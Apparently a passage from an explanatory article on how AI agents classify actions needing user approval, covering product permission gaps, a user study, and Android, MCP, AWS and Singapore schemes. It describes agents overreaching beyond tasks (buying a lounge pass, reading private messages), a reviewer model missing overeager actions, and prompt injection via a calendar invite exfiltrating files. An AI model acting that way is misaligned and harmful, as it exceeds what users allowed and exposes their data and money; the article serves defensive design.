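The other products had different problems:

- Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, gave users no way to withdraw access to a folder within an old session. The session kept the permission if the user reopened it.
- Codex had a clear switch for its reviewer model, which was off by default, but the switch applied to every tool in the session.
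- ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action covered by a permission, and the researchers found no way to approve any in advance. OpenAI's current settings do offer this to some users.
- ChatGPT's agent mode had no permissions to set for its remote browser. It opened Gmail there without the permission that chat mode would have needed.

Michael and Roesner conclude that commercial agents often make users choose between constant prompts and a reviewer model they can't inspect or control. This is less true of Claude Code and Codex, whose makers publish the reviewer's rules. The researchers could observe the products only from the outside, and the companies may have changed them since.

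### Most people choose "ask"

Yan's simulated day tested whether people who write their own rules get better protection. The 113 participants were US adults who didn't work in software. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's email, travel and banking tasks. In the other seven, the agent went beyond what the tasks required, for example by trying to buy a $25 airport lounge pass, read private messages and post publicly that the user was travelling.

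One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided on only the ten actions that a reviewer model had passed on to a person, which included all seven cases of overreach. Each person in the third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of the four action classes, and the agent then followed those rules.

| Group | Participants | Average prompts | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when asked |
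|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Had a reviewer model | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Wrote their own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

After adjusting for the actions and their order, Yan found that the people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those asked to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with a reviewer model, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

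Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions to be made case by case, and then approved two thirds of the overreach that the agent asked about. They individually approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. Every attempt to read private information that day was overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without stopping any necessary work, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it for that class, while 23 chose "ask".

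The experiment doesn't explain why this group approved so much. People who chose "never" for a class saw no prompts about it, so the prompts went to people who were already more open to such actions. That could explain part of the higher approval rate, but not why the group blocked less overreach in total, because that figure includes everything the "never" rules stopped.

Participants had no real money or data at stake, and the study took about 11 minutes. The four classes were broad, and finer ones might have led to more decisive rules. Yan also added people to the third group after the initial random assignment, but the gap was similar (25.0 points) among those who had joined before then. The groups differed in other ways besides who wrote the rules, so the result doesn't show that user rules would protect less in other designs. It does show that letting users write the rules may not make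 the agent any safer. All three groups reported feeling highly in control.

Yan suggests showing users how often a rule would interrupt them and proposing narrower rules as they use the agent. For example, after an owner has approved several payments to the same cleaner, the agent could offer to stop asking about that cleaner. The findings of *Let the Agent Do It?* are a reason for caution, because repeated approvals may reflect tiredness rather than a lasting preference. Yan's proposal would at least require the user to confirm the new rule.

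### Common schemes so far

Android has used a common scheme for phone apps for years, in which Google gives each permission a protection level. Android grants a "normal" permission, such as internet access, when the user installs the app. For a "dangerous" permission, such as access to contacts or the camera, the app has to ask the user while it is running. A "signature" permission goes only to apps signed with the same digital key as the software that defined it. Developers can look up the levels in Google's documentation.

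The first versions of iOS and Android left much of a user's data open to apps. Apple and Google limited that access only after several years, privacy scandals and action by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) recount this history in *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief for Stanford University, and argue that agents are at a similar stage and that protections will be harder to standardise later.

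The closest thing agents have to a shared vocabulary comes from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to outside tools. As Model Context Protocol (2026) explains in a blog post from March, a tool can carry four yes-or-no labels:

- Read-only: the tool doesn't change anything.
- Destructive: it may do more than add something new.
- Idempotent: repeating the same call is safe, so the agent can retry after a failure.
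- Open-world: it deals with outside people or systems, whose content may be hostile.

A tool without labels counts as able to change things, potentially destructive, unsafe to repeat and able to interact with outside systems. These defaults are cautious, but not all agent software follows them strictly. Codex uses the labels to decide which tool calls need approval. As of March, no product using the protocol showed the labels to users in its approval prompts.

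In *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, AWS recommends that companies that build agents sort the agents' actions into three tiers. An agent takes "autonomous" actions, which are low-risk and reversible, without asking. It also takes medium-risk "notify" actions, but tells an operator. It needs a person's consent for "approve" actions, which are high-risk or irreversible. AWS advises companies to enforce the tiers in software that sits between the agent and its tools.

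In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything the user has chosen to check, such as purchases above a certain amount. Its examples of irreversible actions are permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments.

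The framework also describes how companies have applied such ideas. Dayos, which automates office work, scored each type of IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests itself, needs an engineer's approval for 30%, and doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Tencent's coding agent reads files without asking but needs approval to edit them, and that approval lasts only for the session.

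The US standards agency, NIST, launched an initiative on agent standards in February 2026, and its first paper is about whether existing login and identity standards could cover agents, according to Genasci Smith and colleagues. That work could help a bank check whom an agent represents, but it doesn't set out which actions need a person's approval. Genasci Smith and colleagues want the law to require consent before certain high-stakes actions, in areas such as finance. A draft Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, would have agent providers register with the FTC and would have NIST write technical standards, but it wouldn't yet require companies to implement them.

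| Scheme | Classes | Who puts an action in a class | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android | Normal, dangerous, signature | Google, for Android's own permissions | The operating system |
| MCP | Four yes-or-no labels | The tool's maker | The agent's maker, if it chooses to |
| AWS | Autonomous, notify, approve | The company using the scheme | That company, through software outside the agent |
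| Singapore | High-stakes, irreversible, unusual, user-defined | The company, and sometimes the user | The company, preferably through software |

### Five actions under two schemes

Neither AWS nor the Model Context Protocol publishes its own classification of these five actions, so the table applies their definitions.

| Action | AWS's tiers | MCP's labels | Same result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | Autonomous | Read-only, so the agent can skip the confirmation | Yes |
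| Rename a file | Autonomous, because it is easy to undo | Arguably destructive, so the agent should show a warning | No |
| Send an email | Approve, because nobody can reliably unsend it | Open-world but not destructive | Unclear |
| Pay $50 | Approve, or perhaps notify if a refund is easy | Open-world but not destructive | Unclear |
| Delete a database | Approve | Destructive, so the agent should show a warning | Yes |

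The schemes differ because AWS considers how much harm an action could do and whether someone can reverse it, while the destructive label separates adding something from changing or removing what exists. Sending an email adds a message and making a payment adds a transaction, so neither is destructive in that sense.

An agent that asked only before destructive actions would check with the user before renaming a photo but email the company's whole customer list without asking. An agent that asked before everything except read-only actions would also ask before sending that email or making a payment, but it would interrupt its user far more often. Two products could therefore use the same public labels and still behave very differently. A useful standard would have to define both the classes and what an agent does for each.

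IMDA, AWS and OpenAI, in its three confirmation levels, agree about emails, payments and deletion, which would make a reasonable core for a common standard. They agree less about small changes to files, where a mistake usually does less harm.

### How safety engineers set levels

Safety engineering has a more systematic way to assign criticality classes, which rank actions by how much harm they could do and how hard they are to undo. ISO 26262, the international standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, rates each hazard on three scales. Severity, from 1 to 3, measures how badly people could be hurt. Exposure, from 1 to 4, measures how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. Controllability, from 1 to 3, measures how hard it would be for the driver to avoid the harm.

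The standard combines these ratings in a table, which is equivalent to adding them up. A total of 10 gives level D, the strictest. A total of 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, while a lower total needs only ordinary quality control. A sudden loss of braking might score 3 for severity, 4 for exposure and 3 for controllability, which makes it level D. If nearly every driver could easily avoid the harm, controllability would fall to 1 and the level would fall to B.

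An agent standard could use the same arithmetic, with lost money or data in place of injuries:

| Action | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a file | 1 | 4 | 1 | None (6) |
| Pay $50 by bank transfer | 1 | 4 | 3 | B (8) |
| Delete a database that has a backup | 3 | 4 | 1 | B (8) |
| Delete the only copy of a database | 3 | 4 | 3 | D (10) |

These ratings are illustrative, but they show why the name of an action isn't enough to classify it. Having a backup lowers the deletion's rating by two levels. The amount of a payment also matters, so the standard would have to specify where a small loss becomes a serious one. That figure would be a public threshold, and as with the limits in payment rules, a large payment could be split into smaller ones to stay below it.

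IEC 61508, a more general standard for safety-related electronics, also sets how reliable a safeguard must be at each level. A safeguard that rarely has to act must fail less than one time in ten at level 1, one in 100 at level 2, one in 1,000 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 4. In Anthropic's March test, Claude Code's reviewer missed 17% of overeager actions, which would be too many even for level 1. The comparison is loose, because the reviewer runs all day and the standard's limits for such safeguards are set in failures per hour. The standard also has many requirements besides the failure rate. None of the agent schemes sets such a target, so an agent could put an action in the strictest class and still often fail to ask.

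### When context changes the class

The same action can deserve different treatment in different settings. Dayos's agent resets passwords itself once the user agrees, because an IT department can easily correct a mistake. OpenAI's developer guide has the user complete the final step of a password change, because someone who loses control of a personal account may struggle to get it back. Both decisions are sensible, so a standard that put all password changes in one class would be wrong for one of these settings.

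Risk also depends on what else the agent can do. The Model Context Protocol's post says that a tool for searching emails isn't safe or dangerous by itself. It discusses what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An agent with all three might follow instructions in a malicious calendar invitation and send someone the user's files. Android has a similar weakness. Internet access is harmless for many apps, but an app that can also read the user's contacts can upload them.

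More detailed classes are only a partial answer. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, recommend classifying actions by reversibility and impact. They warn that very coarse classes block safe actions, while very fine ones make the classification a burden to maintain.

A standard could instead set a minimum class for each action and list the circumstances that raise it. The user's original request might normally be enough approval for sending an email, but the agent would need fresh confirmation if it had read an untrusted web page since then. Contributors to MCP are considering labels that would let an agent's software apply such rules. Makers could publish the circumstances without revealing how they detect hostile text. Users could make the rules stricter, for instance by requiring confirmation for all emails to customers.

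A rule that depends on context takes longer to explain than "ask before sending". But car makers already have to rate the same fault differently in different driving situations, so a common standard for agents can also account for context if it is written carefully.

### Tool makers who mislabel their tools

A common scheme works only if tools are labeled accurately. MCP's labels come from the tool's maker, who could label a tool read-only even though it deletes files. When contributors first proposed the labels, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered how software could use a label that couldn't be trusted. The contributors compromised by treating every label as a hint. According to the official documentation, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, software should never base decisions about using a tool on labels from an untrusted source.

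Android gives developers less reason to lie because it blocks apps from using any permission they haven't declared, such as camera access. An MCP tool that understates its powers keeps them and gets fewer checks. An agent standard could copy Android by having the system that runs a tool give it only the access its label implies, so that a tool labeled read-only couldn't delete anything. This is harder for a tool that runs on someone else's computer, where the agent's maker can't restrict it.

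Someone other than the tool's maker could also assign the labels. Yan had three people independently classify 120 tools from their written descriptions, and they largely agreed, scoring 0.88 for the type of action, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Careful reviewers can therefore apply this kind of scheme fairly consistently, at least when the descriptions are honest.

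A language model was less dependable. On 100 tools it hadn't seen, it matched the people's main label 90% of the time. Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action, and the model's labels let through 14% of the tools the rule should have stopped. Sending uncertain cases to a person reduced this to 11%, but needlessly interrupted 7% of the other tools, up from 4%. The model also gave inconsistent labels to five of ten difficult tools when it classified them repeatedly.

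Both the people and the model read only the maker's description, so a convincing lie could fool either. A standard would need someone to run the tools and check what they do, at least for the classes where a wrong label could cause serious harm.

### One scheme for attackers to study

If every agent used the same classes, attackers would have only one scheme to learn. They would learn little from the classes alone, since users already see them in confirmations. A mistake in the scheme would be more dangerous, because every product would share it. If all agents asked only before actions that are labeled destructive under MCP, an attacker could hide instructions to email private files to an outside address, and no agent would ask the user first.

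Attackers have found gaps like this on phones. Android malware often gets users to turn on accessibility features, which are meant to help people with disabilities by letting an app read the screen and press buttons. That one approval can give the malware much of the access it would otherwise need several permissions to get.

On the other hand, more people would look for mistakes in a shared scheme, and one revision could fix them for everyone. But a shared scheme can be slow to change. OpenAI withdrew a faulty reviewer policy after four days, whereas MCP's labels had existed for almost a year by March 2026 and all five proposals to extend them were still open, including one based on problems that GitHub and OpenAI had run into in practice. A standard is therefore better suited to action classes, which change slowly, than to detectors, which makers may have to update within hours of an attack.

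A common dollar limit would be more open to abuse than common classes, because a dishonest supplier could exploit the same figure in every product. The standard could instead require a running total of payments to each payee and let makers and owners set the limit.
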